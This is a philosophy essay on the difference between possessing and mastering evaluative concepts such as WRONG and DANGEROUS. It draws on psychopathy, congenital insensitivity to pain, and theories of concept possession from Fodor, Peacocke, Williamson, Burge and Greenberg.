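# Having an Evaluative Concept Without Mastering It: Psychopathy, Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, and Correct Classification

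## The question and the two clinical cases

Philosophers distinguish between having a concept and understanding it well. Most people, for example, can think about inflation and hold opinions on it while understanding it rather poorly. The distinction becomes contentious with evaluative concepts, which present something as good or bad in some respect, because on some views nobody fully understands these concepts without having certain feelings. Two cases illustrate the issue. A man hears that a nurse has been stealing from her dying patients. He correctly says that this is wrong, but he feels nothing about it. A woman who has been unable to feel pain from birth tells her nephew, correctly, that a lit stove is dangerous and that he should keep away from it. Stoves have burned her several times without causing her any pain.

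Both of them give the right answer, but it may still seem that neither quite knows what they are talking about. He has learned which acts people call wrong, and she has learned which objects people call dangerous, yet something seems to be missing. The man resembles some people with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotion, lack of remorse and antisocial conduct. The woman has congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP), a rare inherited condition. Whether either of them is missing anything depends on what it takes to understand a concept, which in turn depends on what a concept is.

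### Same extension, different concept

A concept, as the term is used here, is a constituent of thought. The thought that the stove is dangerous and the thought that the ice is not dangerous share a constituent, the concept of being dangerous. Writers often put the names of concepts in capitals, as Blaiklock does in *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts* (2023), so DANGEROUS is the concept and "dangerous" is one English word for it.

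WRONG and CRUEL are clear examples of evaluative concepts. DANGEROUS is a less obvious one, since an engineer can estimate the chance that a stove will burn someone. But to call the stove dangerous is to say that it may do harm, and harm is bad for whoever suffers it. Peter Goldie, a philosopher Blaiklock discusses, also connects the concept with emotion. On his view, someone who knows that the ice is dangerous knows that it merits fear.

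The extension of a concept is everything to which the concept correctly applies. The extension of WRONG is all wrong acts, including those nobody ever found out about. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) defined extension for words rather than concepts, as the class of all things of which a general term is true, and distinguished it from meaning. His example was the phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". Perhaps every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa. (The example works better if limited to vertebrates, since insects have a heart of sorts but no kidneys.) If so, the two phrases have the same extension but different meanings, since a heart pumps blood and a kidney filters it. Someone could know what both phrases mean and still be surprised to learn that they are true of the same animals.

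Suppose that two people sort a few hundred vertebrates into those that qualify and those that don't. One listens for a heartbeat, and the other looks for kidneys on a scan. They will produce the same groups, so nobody who looked only at the groups could tell which person was using which concept. To find out, one could ask each of them why they put a given animal in its group, or give them a new case, such as a patient who has had both kidneys removed and lives on dialysis. The person who listens for a heartbeat would include the patient, and the person who looks for kidneys would not.

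Evaluative concepts are fairly prone to this problem because other concepts often apply to nearly the same things. In a careful household, the things in the kitchen that are dangerous to a small child may be exactly the things its parents forbid it to touch: the stove, the knives, the kettle and the bleach. A child who avoids all of them might be thinking DANGEROUS, or only FORBIDDEN. Wrong acts likewise overlap heavily with the acts that other people condemn. A man who tracked only condemnation would do well on any list of ordinary cases. He would make mistakes only where people condemn an act that isn't wrong or fail to condemn one that is, for instance in a town where everybody approves of something vile.

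### Sorting, possession and mastery

Someone who suspects that an agent "doesn't really know" what is wrong or dangerous could be doubting any of three things. They may doubt that the agent sorts cases correctly, in line with the concept's extension. They may doubt that the agent possesses the concept at all, meaning that the agent can have thoughts in which it figures, however poorly the agent understands it. Or they may doubt that the agent has mastered the concept, meaning that the agent understands it fully or nearly so.

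A test can measure sorting directly, but only if the tester already knows the concept's extension. This is easy enough with kidneys, but people dispute the extension of WRONG. The tester therefore has to use acts that almost everyone condemns or almost everyone permits, which are the cases that someone using a stand-in concept is most likely to sort correctly. As a result, a high score is weaker evidence about WRONG than about an uncontroversial concept, unless the test includes cases that separate wrongness from disapproval.

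Possessing a concept is a standing state, which Blaiklock distinguishes from employing the concept in a particular thought or remark. The woman at the stove still possesses DANGEROUS while she is thinking about lunch. Possessing a concept is neither necessary nor sufficient for sorting things correctly. The child in the kitchen may sort correctly without having DANGEROUS. A mushroom picker who takes a death cap for a harmless species has sorted it incorrectly, but he must have the concept POISONOUS to think, mistakenly, that the mushroom is not poisonous.

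There is presumably a limit to how badly someone can classify cases and still have the concept. Blaiklock considers a person who can recite the definition of torture but consistently fails to recognise unmistakable cases of it, and denies that this person has the concept even in a minimal sense. That seems right, though philosophers disagree about how much error is compatible with having a concept, and about how far a speaker can rely on better-informed people to compensate for it.

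Blaiklock uses the same example to distinguish having a concept from understanding it more deeply. Someone who can reliably tell torture from humane punishment, or from suffering inflicted in self-defence, understands in one sense what torture is. Someone who has undergone torture, or imagined it very vividly, seems to understand it in a further sense. Blaiklock admits that this further sense needs more explanation and may vary from concept to concept.

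This may not be a matter of the *concept* at all. An oncologist who has never had cancer lacks her patients' knowledge of what it is like, but she knows what the disease is, and her understanding of CANCER does not seem inferior to theirs. If torture works the same way, the survivor knows more about torture without having a better mastery of TORTURE. Anyone who thinks evaluative concepts are different has to explain why. The usual answer is that understanding a value requires understanding what makes a certain emotional response to it appropriate. Whether that answer is right is one of the main points in dispute, and the torture example alone can't settle it.

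Talk of "grasping" a concept obscures the difference between having it and mastering it. As Blaiklock points out, the word can mean possessing a concept minimally, understanding it more substantially, or acquiring either the possession or the understanding. Two people who argue about whether a psychopath grasps WRONG may therefore not be disagreeing. One may mean that the psychopath can think about wrongness and the other that he understands it badly, and they could both be correct.

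### The two conditions

*Psychopathy* (2021), a medical review, puts the prevalence of psychopathy at about 1% of the general population and up to 25% of prisoners. Researchers usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a rating scale by the psychologist Robert Hare. According to Cooke (2018), in *Psychopathic Personality Disorder*, a trained assessor interviews the person and reviews the files, looking for lifetime patterns of behaviour and personality that bear on twenty items. Each item gets 0, 1 or 2 points, so the total runs from 0 to 40. The usual cut-off is 30, although *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders* reports that Scandinavian studies have used 25. Neither cut-off marks a natural boundary. The total expresses how closely someone resembles a prototypical psychopath, and the research cited in *The Risk,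 Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* treats psychopathy as a dimension along which people vary. Cooke also warns that the score is a fallible estimate of the disorder, and that confusing the two is like confusing an IQ score with intelligence.

CIP is much rarer. GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, a reference text for clinicians, gives a prevalence of about one in a million, based on fewer than thirty known cases in the United Kingdom. People with CIP feel no pain from injury, heat or inflammation from birth, because the nerve cells that respond to damage either failed to develop or do not work. A clinician can test for this by pressing a pen onto the nail bed with a force of five to ten kilograms, which most people find unbearable. Touch, vibration and the sense of limb position typically remain normal. People with variants in the genes SCN9A or PRDM12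 usually have normal intellect, while most of those with variants in NTRK1 have some intellectual disability. The SCN9A form is closest to the case a philosopher would want. According to Human Disease Genes' *clinical characteristics*, people with it feel no pain and have no sense of smell, but they do feel touch, pressure, tickle, warmth and cold, and their intelligence is normal.

Psychopathy reduces emotional response to other people. The relevant PCL-R items are lack of remorse or guilt, shallow affect, and lack of empathy. People with psychopathy still feel a good deal. They can be angry, disappointed or in pain, and the checklist itself includes proneness to boredom, which is an unpleasant feeling.

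The emotional items are also a small part of the total. Somebody who scored zero on all three of them and the maximum on the other seventeen would reach 34, well over the cut-off. Such a profile would be very odd, and perhaps no assessor has ever met one, but it is possible, so a high total does not guarantee that someone lacks guilt or empathy. The items also measure more than emotion. Cooke breaks "shallow affect" down into eight separate traits, including being uncaring, lacking anxiety and being insincere. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* assigns ten of the twenty items to a factor for lifestyle and antisocial behaviour, which includes impulsivity and irresponsibility. So if people with high scores turned out to understand WRONG badly, weak emotion would be one of several possible explanations.

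CIP removes the sensation of pain but, as far as anyone has looked, leaves emotion largely intact. In *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity*, Zhang, Sharif and colleagues (2016) examined and interviewed five adults with the PRDM12 form and found that they felt the full normal range of emotions, including painful ones. The sample was small, and four of the five came from one extended family, but Zhang and colleagues report that people with the SCN9A and NTRK1 forms also feel emotional pain. According to GeneReviews, people with CIP typically learn that others have pain and tend to respond to it normally. The loss of sensation is not always total. One of Zhang and colleagues' patients was insensitive only in the limbs and head, and a few people with CIP have neuropathic pain, which arises from the nerves themselves.

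The condition therefore bears differently on two concepts. PAIN is a concept of a sensation that the woman at the stove has never had. The condition bears less directly on DANGEROUS, because burns still blister and scar, so she can see the harm that a stove does and be afraid of it. But she did not learn about danger from pain early in life, as people ordinarily do. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a Turkish boy with CIP whose family discovered his insensitivity when he was fifteen months old, after hot liquid burned his face, neck and body, apparently without hurting him. Other people have to teach such children what they would have learned from pain. Woods (2012), in *Congenital Insensitivity/Indifference to Pain*, a guide for families from the charity Contact, therefore lists teaching children "what is dangerous" as part of their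 care.

Philosophers who ask whether understanding values requires emotion tend to imagine someone with no emotions at all, and Blaiklock collects several examples. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni imagine a creature without any emotional experience and doubt that it could see the point of evaluating things. Michelle Montague uses Data, the android in *Star Trek*, on the assumption that he has no emotions, and suggests that he could know which things have value without knowing what value is. No patient with psychopathy or CIP is in that position. If the man turned out not to understand WRONG, it would not follow that a creature needs emotion in general to understand it, because he has plenty of emotions and is deficient in particular ones. And if the woman understands DANGEROUS perfectly well, that may be because she has been frightened as often as anyone else.

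## What it takes to have a concept

Having a concept can be defined as being able to have thoughts that involve it. This definition doesn't explain what gives someone that ability, so we can't use it to tell whether the woman at the stove has the concept DANGEROUS or has only learned when to apply the label. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for having a concept, some about what a thinker can pick out in the world and others about how one of the thinker's thoughts leads to another.

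### Sorting as a test

The simplest proposal is that someone has a concept if they can reliably tell the things it applies to from the things it doesn't. On this view, a person has RED if they can separate red things from the rest. An experimenter can check this by watching what a subject does, so the subject doesn't have to speak. In *Having Concepts* (2004), Fodor says cognitive psychologists routinely use this test, though he thinks they are wrong to.

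A thermostat is a problem for the proposal. It can switch the heating on whenever the room falls below 18 degrees, more reliably than any person in the house, yet it has no thoughts about the cold. A parrot trained to say "red" at the sight of red things is a harder case, because parrots do have minds. But suppose the parrot makes no further connections. It doesn't take the red thing to be coloured, expect it not to be green, or associate it with yesterday's apple. Its squawk sounds like a report that something is red, but the parrot doesn't seem to have that thought.

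Reliable sorting can also depend on an accidental cue. If the trainer always holds the red cards in his left hand, the parrot may get every card right by watching the hand, without responding to colour. Fodor imagines someone who has the concept BARKER but not the concept DOG, in a world where all dogs bark and nothing else does. This person can separate the dogs from everything else without thinking of anything as a dog.

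The natural repair is to count new cases too, such as a silent dog or a barking seal, but Fodor argues that this isn't enough. Every possible triangle is a closed figure with three sides, and vice versa, so no case could distinguish someone who sorts by angles from someone who sorts by sides. Yet a person might have one of these concepts without the other. Fodor concludes that sorting guarantees possession of a concept only if the person sorts according to that concept, which requires already having it. The proposal is therefore circular as a definition. The objection is weaker against treating sorting as evidence of having a concept. New cases may never leave only one candidate, but they can rule out many, and the rivals that matter in practice, such as FORBIDDEN for DANGEROUS, don't apply to all the same cases.

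Correct sorting isn't necessary either. Fodor points out that some dogs died long ago without leaving a trace, and others may look so like cats that nobody could tell. If having DOG required sorting all of them, nobody would have it. A defender of the sorting requirement would have to limit it to typical instances in good conditions. Fodor thinks this fails too, because good conditions don't combine as concepts do. The best time to recognise something blue is in daylight, and the best time to recognise a night-flying bird is at night. Anyone who has both concepts can combine them to think about night-flying bluebirds, but being good at spotting blue things and night-fliers doesn't make a person any good at spotting night-flying bluebirds. This argument seems weaker than Fodor takes it to be, because a defender could require sorting only for simple concepts such as BLUE, and say that someone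 has a complex concept when they have its parts and can combine them.

Ordinary mistakes are a more direct problem. The mushroom picker's mistake came from lacking information about one mushroom. Verdejo (2018), in *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*, distinguishes such mistakes from conceptual errors, which come from a poor grasp of the concept itself, as when someone in normal conditions keeps judging yellow tables to be blue. Verdejo argues that people can have a concept even if they make conceptual errors. Colour blindness is harder to classify. Fodor notes that a sorting condition on RED would plausibly deny the concept to colour-blind people, and he leaves open whether there is any fact of the matter. But a colour-blind electrician who reads that the red wire is live and warns a colleague about it seems to be thinking about red.

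### Thinking of dogs as dogs

Fodor's own condition is much shorter. To have DOG is just to be able to think about dogs as such. The words "as such" exclude people who think about dogs only under some other description. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, someone could think about Granny's favourite animals without having DOG. Fodor's case rests largely on the failure of the alternatives, but his condition also fits the fact that people can have a concept and be hopeless at applying it, because it depends on what they can think about rather than what they know.

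Verdejo calls this ability an uncontroversial necessary condition, but it doesn't help with hard cases. We couldn't know whether the parrot thinks of the card as red without already knowing whether it has RED. In *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, Wikforss makes this complaint about Timothy Williamson's similar view that thinking a thought, with any attitude towards it, is enough for grasping it. She finds this view impossible to deny, but says it doesn't explain what makes something a thought with one content rather than another.

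Fodor's explanation appeals to law-like connections with the world rather than to what thinkers can do. Rives (2005), in *Concepts*, lists him among those who hold that these connections give a concept its content. Roughly, a symbol in someone's mind is about dogs because a law connects dogs to that symbol. Even if this theory works for dogs, it's difficult to apply to WRONG, since it isn't obvious that wrongness can affect anybody's mind.

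The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition that is easier to test, called the generality constraint. As Ludwig states it in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* (1994), a thinker who can think that *a* is F and has a concept of *b* can also think that *b* is F, provided that *b* is the sort of thing that could be F. For example, someone who can think that the stove is dangerous, and can think about a particular kettle, must be able to think that the kettle is dangerous. They needn't be able to think that the number seven is dangerous, because a number isn't the sort of thing that could be.

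The argument for the constraint starts from the idea that different thoughts share constituents. Suppose someone could think that the stove is dangerous, and could think about the kettle in many ways, but could never think that the kettle is dangerous. There would be little reason to believe that the thought about the stove had a separate part meaning "dangerous", since it might be a single, undivided alarm. Fodor describes a similar feature of human minds, systematicity: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. He treats this as a psychological law that needs explaining, whereas Evans's constraint is a condition on having concepts at all.

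The thermostat fails the constraint because it has nothing to recombine. The parrot also fails if it only says "red" in front of red things. But passing doesn't show which concept somebody has. A child who has FORBIDDEN instead of DANGEROUS passes, because the child can think that the kettle is forbidden, that the spoons are not, and that if the stove is forbidden then the grill probably is too.

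### Compelling transitions

Christopher Peacocke tried to specify what distinguishes one concept from another. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), the book that Ludwig reviews, Peacocke identifies each concept by a possession condition, a statement of what a thinker must be like in order to have it. The condition often concerns transitions in thought that the thinker finds compelling. AND is the easiest example. In Ludwig's account, a thinker has AND if and only if the thinker has exactly one concept C such that he or she finds transitions of these forms primitively compelling, and does so because they are of these forms:

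- from *p* and *q*, as separate premises, to *p* C *q*
- from *p* C *q* to *p*
- from *p* C *q* to *q*

To find a transition *primitively* compelling, a thinker must find it compelling, must not do so because they inferred it from something else, and must not need to treat its correctness as answerable to anything further in order to have the concept. Someone who goes from "the stove is on and the door is open" to "the stove is on" only because a logic teacher vouched for the step doesn't find it primitively compelling.

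The letter C is a placeholder, so the condition doesn't assume that the thinker already has AND. The transitions also determine what C means, because Peacocke assigns C whatever meaning makes them preserve truth. The transition from separate premises preserves truth only if *p* C *q* is true when *p* and *q* both are. If *p* C *q* could be true while *p* was false, the transition to *p* would lead from a truth to a falsehood, so *p* C *q* must be false whenever *p* is. For the same reason, the transition to *q* requires *p* C *q* to be false whenever *q* is. These requirements cover all four combinations of truth and falsehood for *p* and *q*, and together they give the truth table for "and".

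Part of the condition for having RED is that, in suitable circumstances, the thinker must be disposed to judge of something they perceive that it is C. Peacocke therefore keeps a version of the sorting condition for some concepts. His approach also has an answer to Fodor's triangles. Verdejo's example is SQUARE and REGULAR DIAMOND, which apply to exactly the same shapes. They are two concepts because knowing what it takes for something to count as square is different from knowing what it takes for it to count as a regular diamond.

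A similar condition for DANGEROUS might require the thinker to find it compelling to go from "this is likely to injure someone" to "this is dangerous", and from "this is dangerous" to "there is a reason to keep away from this". Some philosophers would also require a feeling such as fear.

Fodor would ask why those two transitions count and others don't. If every inference a person draws with a concept were necessary for having it, no two people would share any concepts, because everyone has some beliefs, about stoves for example, that others don't. If only some inferences are necessary, we need a principle for choosing them. Fodor thinks this principle would have to distinguish inferences that hold in virtue of meaning from all others, and he agrees with Quine that nobody has managed to draw that distinction. The three transitions for AND still look like the right ones, but the two for DANGEROUS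 are closer to a guess.

### Experts who reject the inference

Williamson objects that no such transition is necessary, even for simple logical words. An expert could reject any proposed inference and still have the concept. Wikforss retells Williamson's case of Peter, who doubts that every vixen is a vixen. Peter holds a theory on which "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F, and his time on the internet has led him to believe that there are no vixens. He is wrong on both points, but he speaks English as well as anyone else, and he doubts the sentence because he understands it.

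Modus ponens is the rule that leads from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", and some philosophers hold that nobody understands "if" without accepting it. Vann McGee, a distinguished logician, published what he took to be counterexamples. *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a set of course notes on Williamson, describes one of them. Just before the 1980 American presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. A well-informed voter believed that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But the voter had no reason to believe that, because if Reagan lost, the likely winner was Carter. Most philosophers think that McGee is mistaken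 and that modus ponens is valid, but it would be absurd to say that he doesn't understand "if".

This objection applies at least as strongly to the concept DANGEROUS. Imagine a safety engineer who, after thirty years of reading accident reports, has persuaded herself that only procedures are dangerous, never objects. She agrees that a lit stove will burn anyone who touches it but denies that it is dangerous. Her colleagues think this is silly, but they argue with her about it, which would make no sense if she were talking about something else.

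A defender of Peacocke might say that the engineer is disposed to make the inference and that her theory blocks the disposition. But according to the course notes, Williamson's deviant thinkers may be so committed that nothing would change their minds. Positing a hidden disposition in the brain would be speculative, and even if people had one, that would be a contingent fact about them, not part of what it is to have the concept. The defender might instead say that the engineer only partially understands DANGEROUS. Verdejo notes that Peacocke meant his conditions to describe full mastery, so people who don't meet them might still count as having the concept in a looser sense. But there is no obvious gap in the engineer's understanding of danger.

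Inferentialists hold that having a concept requires accepting certain inferences. Paul Boghossian, for example, proposed that to have the concept BOCHE, expressed by an old term of abuse for Germans, one must be willing to infer that a German is a Boche and that a Boche is cruel. Williamson answered that he and Boghossian were both counterexamples, since they understood the word and neither would make those inferences. In *How to Use a Concept You Reject*, McCullagh accepts Williamson's argument as sound, but observes that people who reject the inferences use the concept only to specify what somebody thinks or says, as in "John thinks that Klaus is a Boche". They never judge that Klaus is one, or that he isn't. So accepting the inferences might still be necessary for using the concept directly.

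This distinction is useful for evaluative concepts, because a person might be able to think about what others consider wrong without ever judging anything wrong. It doesn't help with the safety engineer, though, because she uses DANGEROUS directly when she denies that the stove is dangerous.

Wikforss has a better reply to the engineer's case. She agrees with Williamson that no single sentence is a test of understanding, but thinks a thinker's beliefs taken together still matter. Williamson says that orthodoxy elsewhere can make up for unorthodoxy at one point. The engineer keeps children away from stoves, fears for people who follow bad procedures, and expects dangerous things to end in injury. If she gave all that up as well, and applied the word mainly to cushions, it would no longer be credible that she was thinking about danger. Williamson would explain the difference by her causal connection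 with a community that uses the word. Wikforss objects that having a concept can't consist in such a connection, since, as Williamson accepts, two people can share a concept without any causal contact.

Other critics concede less to Williamson. Boghossian, in *Williamson on the A Priori and the Analytic* (2010), argues that Williamson's deviant logician Simon is not an intelligible counterexample to the rule for inferring *p* or inferring *q* from "*p* and *q*". Warren, in *Defending Understanding-Assent Links* (2021), holds that Williamson's arguments fail even against requirements about particular sentences. In any case, Williamson's target is a strict link, on which understanding and assent can never occur apart. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* treats this as only one way of connecting them.

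Boghossian may well be right about AND. It is hard to describe someone who believes that the stove is on and the door is open, refuses to conclude that the stove is on, and still means *and*. But AND is an unusually favourable example, as Ludwig says, because its truth table gives its whole meaning. DANGEROUS and WRONG have connections with many other concepts, and people disagree about nearly all of them, so Wikforss's looser requirement seems better for evaluative concepts. However, it is vague about how many of these connections a person can reject before they no longer have the concept.

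### Two sorters and a hundred situations

To compare the conditions, suppose Ruth and Omar label the same 100 photographs of situations in a factory "dangerous" or "safe". Ruth looks for warning signs, while Omar looks for anything that could injure someone. The factory is well run, so all 40 hazards have a sign and none of the 60 harmless situations does. Ruth and Omar both label every photograph correctly.

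Now they get 20 new photographs of electric fences.

| New situation | Number | Ruth's label | Omar's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live fence with a sign | 5 | dangerous | dangerous |
| Live fence whose sign has blown down | 5 | safe | dangerous |
| Disconnected fence with a sign | 5 | dangerous | safe |
| Disconnected fence without a sign | 5 | safe | safe |

Omar gets all 20 right and Ruth gets 10, about what she could expect from guessing. Their answers differ only on the live fences without signs and the disconnected fences with signs. Adding more photographs like the other ten would not help distinguish Omar from Ruth, and drawing new cases at random from the factory may not help much. If one situation in 50 has a missing or misplaced sign, a random sample of 100 will contain two such situations on average, but there is about a 13% chance (0.98^100) that it will contain none.

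Someone who isn't thinking about injury can also outscore someone who is. Suppose that Omar, who is thinking about injury, is bad with electricity and overlooks three live cables among the original 40 hazards. He would then score 97 to Ruth's 100.

Both meet the sorting condition on the original hundred, but only Omar meets it on the new twenty. Both can meet the generality constraint. Ruth can think that the boiler room has a warning sign, that the canteen doesn't, and that the canteen would have one if the manager were more careful.

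Whether Ruth meets Fodor's condition depends on whether she treats the signs as evidence of danger, as many sensible visitors do. Fodor similarly allows that sorting pains by behaviour would show that someone has PAIN if they took the behaviour to be a *symptom* of pain. Suppose Ruth learns that an apprentice put the sign on a disconnected fence as a joke. If she changes her label to "safe", she had DANGEROUS all along and was using a poor method. If she insists that the fence is dangerous because it has a sign on it, and that no fact about injury could matter, she is thinking SIGNPOSTED and calling it "dangerous". In Peacocke's terms, she finds the transition from the sign to the label primitively compelling.

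Omar's case isn't settled either. ABLE TO INJURE is not quite the same as DANGEROUS, since a loaded rifle sealed in a vault could injure people but isn't dangerous to anyone where it is. He might also apply his label with complete accuracy yet see no connection between it and keeping away. He would then move from likely injury to danger, but not from danger to a reason for avoidance. If Williamson is right, that wouldn't prove that Omar lacks DANGEROUS, but it would be a good reason to ask him more questions.

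### Animals and young children

None of these conditions explicitly requires language, and Rives cites evidence that humans share at least some conceptual capacities with other species. Whether a dog that avoids lit stoves has DANGEROUS depends on the condition. If reliable sorting were enough, the dog would have the concept, but a heat sensor might have it too. Under the generality constraint, it matters whether the dog's caution is a single reaction to hot stoves or involves something the dog can apply elsewhere. Avoiding a kettle after seeing it scald another dog, or approaching the stove once it was cold, would be some evidence that the dog can apply it elsewhere. Treating something as dangerous to a puppy but not to itself would be better evidence. A dog that did some of this would satisfy the constraint over a small range of thoughts. Verdejo treats possession as all or nothing, which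 is awkward here because there is no obvious point at which the range becomes large enough for the dog to have the concept.

The condition sketched for DANGEROUS is harder for a dog to meet. The dog can presumably go from seeing the stove to expecting pain, and from there to backing away. It is much less clear that it ever thinks there is a *reason* to back away. How much we should require may depend on why we are attributing the concept. Rives points out that Fodor wants a theory of concepts to explain how minds work, whereas Peacocke's purposes are largely epistemological. Crediting the dog with a thought about danger may be enough to explain why it walks round the stove, but someone asking whether its belief is justified will want to know more about how the dog arrived at it.

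A tester can separate DANGEROUS from FORBIDDEN in young children by changing the rules. If a child's parents say she may now touch the kettle, but she still stays away and pulls her little brother back from it, obedience doesn't explain her behavior. She may have no word for danger, and her concept may cover burns and falls but not bleach or thin ice. One could say that she has DANGEROUS but understands it poorly, or that she has a simpler concept, such as HURTS, which DANGEROUS will later replace. Deciding between these descriptions requires an account of what it is to understand a concept better.

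## What mastery adds to possession

If the girl who keeps away from the kettle has DANGEROUS but understands it poorly, then people can think with concepts they don't properly understand. Kent Bach, quoted in Rattan's *Intellect and Concept* (2010), finds this hard to make sense of. He can see how someone might half understand a word, but he doesn't know what understanding a concept could involve beyond possessing it. Most philosophers disagree, largely because of an example by Tyler Burge.

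### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a man with many correct beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He tells his doctor that he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

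Burge then imagines the same man in a different community. His body, medical history and sensations are the same, and he hears and says the same words at the same times, up to the moment when he first reports his fear. But in this community, doctors, dictionary writers and well-informed laypeople also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatic complaints, including the one in his thigh. So when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is using the word correctly and what he says is true.

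In the last step, Burge interprets this second situation as one in which the man in the imagined community probably has no thoughts about arthritis at all. His word doesn't mean arthritis, he has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. He is thinking about a broader category of disease, which philosophers sometimes call "tharthritis". The two men are internally alike, yet one has a false belief about arthritis and the other has a true belief about tharthritis.

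Burge's main conclusion is that what people think depends partly on their society. The more relevant consequence here is that the first man can think with the concept ARTHRITIS while misunderstanding it. He couldn't have a false belief about arthritis if he lacked the concept.

The first man drops his belief and starts looking for another explanation, which counts against the objection that he was also thinking about tharthritis all along. If he had been, his belief would have been true and he would only have chosen the wrong word for it. We would then expect him to tell the doctor that, whatever the right word is, he has the same thing in his thigh as in his wrists.

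Wikforss has questioned whether the patient's mistake concerns the concept at all. The patient may be wrong about a disease, as the mushroom picker was wrong about a mushroom, and if so he may understand ARTHRITIS as well as most people do. Burge stresses that he could have corrected his mistake with any dictionary, but dictionaries contain information about the world as well as about meanings. If, as Quine and Fodor think, nobody has managed to separate the two, it is hard to say which kind of mistake he made.

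### Relying on the doctor

The usual explanation of how the patient manages to think about arthritis is deference: he relies on better-informed speakers to fix what his word applies to. Peacocke allows for this with a weaker set of conditions, since his possession conditions describe full mastery. As Abath (2020), in *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is*, reports, Peacocke gives three conditions that together are enough for it to be true that someone believes that a thing is red:

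- The person is willing to assert, sincerely, a sentence that says so using the word "red" or a translation of it.
- The person has some minimal knowledge of what kind of thing the word stands for, for instance that it is a colour word.
- The person defers to other members of the linguistic community in using the word.

A man blind from birth who says that British postboxes are red can easily meet all three conditions, even though he can't judge by looking whether something is red, as Peacocke's condition for mastering RED requires. These three also adapt easily to WRONG. Someone who calls theft wrong, knows that the word expresses a criticism of conduct, and accepts correction from other people would believe that theft is wrong, whatever he felt about it.

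Abath points out that Peacocke never developed these conditions. They specify when we may describe someone as believing that a postbox is red, but not how deferring to others puts RED into that person's thoughts. This is one of Wikforss's objections. She distinguishes two ways of having a concept without understanding it. In the first, the person isn't fully competent with the concept and has it only because of other speakers or the surrounding world. In the second, the person may use the concept competently but can't give a proper account of it. Wikforss thinks the second is plausible, and it is certainly common, since most people use CHAIR and CAUSE without trouble but struggle to define them.

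She is more doubtful about incompetent users who have a concept by deference. Besides the missing explanation, attributing the concept to them conflicts with one reason for talking about concepts, which is to capture how things look from the thinker's point of view. The patient's fear is sensible if he thinks of arthritis as something that can get into a thigh. If we describe his belief using the doctor's concept, he seems to fear an inflammation of the joints in a place where there is no joint, which isn't how he sees it.

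In *Deferential Concepts*, Recanati (2000) tries to explain both the mechanism and the point of view. In his version of the case, a woman with no idea what arthritis is comes home from the doctor and tells her husband that she has it. Recanati thinks she puts the doctor's word inside something like mental quotation marks, which gives her a deferential concept, roughly *what the doctor calls arthritis*. This concept picks out the same disease as the doctor's, so her belief is about arthritis and not about a word, but she thinks of the disease differently. Recanati compares this to the way "you" in the doctor's "you have arthritis" and "I" in her "I have arthritis" pick out the same woman differently.

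This explains deference, but it has a drawback. On this view, the woman has a different concept of the disease from the doctor's, rather than a poor understanding of the doctor's concept. Nothing Recanati says rules out that she understands her own concept perfectly well. Bach could accept most of this.

It also fits some cases better than others. Andrew Woodfield, to whom Recanati is replying, accepts the mental quotation marks when people knowingly borrow a word they don't understand, but not when they have partly mastered it. Mastery comes in degrees, but quotation marks seem to be either there or not. Recanati answers that there is a continuum between the two. Still, Burge's patient doesn't seem to be borrowing anything, since he thinks he knows what arthritis is and has firm opinions about it.

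### Thoughts without deference

Greenberg (2007) argues in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* that deference is a distraction. Many people seem to think with concepts they haven't mastered, and do so without deferring to anyone. Before most judges had encountered any economic theory, some of them apparently reasoned that a precaution should be taken when its expected utility was greater than its cost. They probably hadn't mastered EXPECTED UTILITY, and they may not have known that anyone else used it, so they had no tendency to defer. Someone who mastered a concept at school but has since forgotten half of it without noticing won't defer either.

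Isaac Newton's use of LIMIT is a more extreme case. A limit is, roughly, the value that a series of numbers gets closer and closer to. Newton had many thoughts about the limits of particular series, often correct ones, but his attempts to explain what a limit is were confused. Arguably nobody alive at the time fully understood the concept, so he had no expert to rely on.

Greenberg also gives an evaluative example. Plausibly, someone who has mastered CRUELTY must be disposed to judge that there is some reason not to do an act they judge cruel. Yet we can easily say that a man thinks an act is cruel but sees no reason at all against it. He may know that other people disagree and believe that they are mistaken, so he need not be deferring to them. Greenberg thinks a whole community could be like this.

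A critic can reply that we shouldn't take these descriptions literally. Perhaps the judges had only the simpler concept WORTH THE TROUBLE, and "expected utility" is just a convenient way to describe it. Greenberg answers that we have little reason to reinterpret these cases unless deference explains the others well, such as the arthritis patient, and he argues that it doesn't. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, also deny that speakers need to defer in order to share content.

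*Thoughts Without Masters* (Greenberg 2010) argues that most theories of content assume an achievement view, on which having a thought that involves a certain concept consists in being disposed to accomplish something, such as drawing the right inferences or sorting objects correctly. Greenberg's alternative is the responsibility view, on which having such a thought consists in being answerable to a standard that goes with the concept. People can be answerable to standards they cannot meet.

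A beginner at chess who moves a knight in a straight line is still playing chess, but has made an illegal move. If concepts work like this, the patient's belief about his thigh counts as a mistake about arthritis because ARTHRITIS sets the standard for it. It is fairly clear why the beginner is answerable to the rules of chess, since she sat down to play chess and the rules are written down. It is less clear what made Newton answerable to the standard for LIMIT, which mathematicians took more than another century to state. Until that is answered, the responsibility view describes what the patient and Newton have in common better than it explains it.

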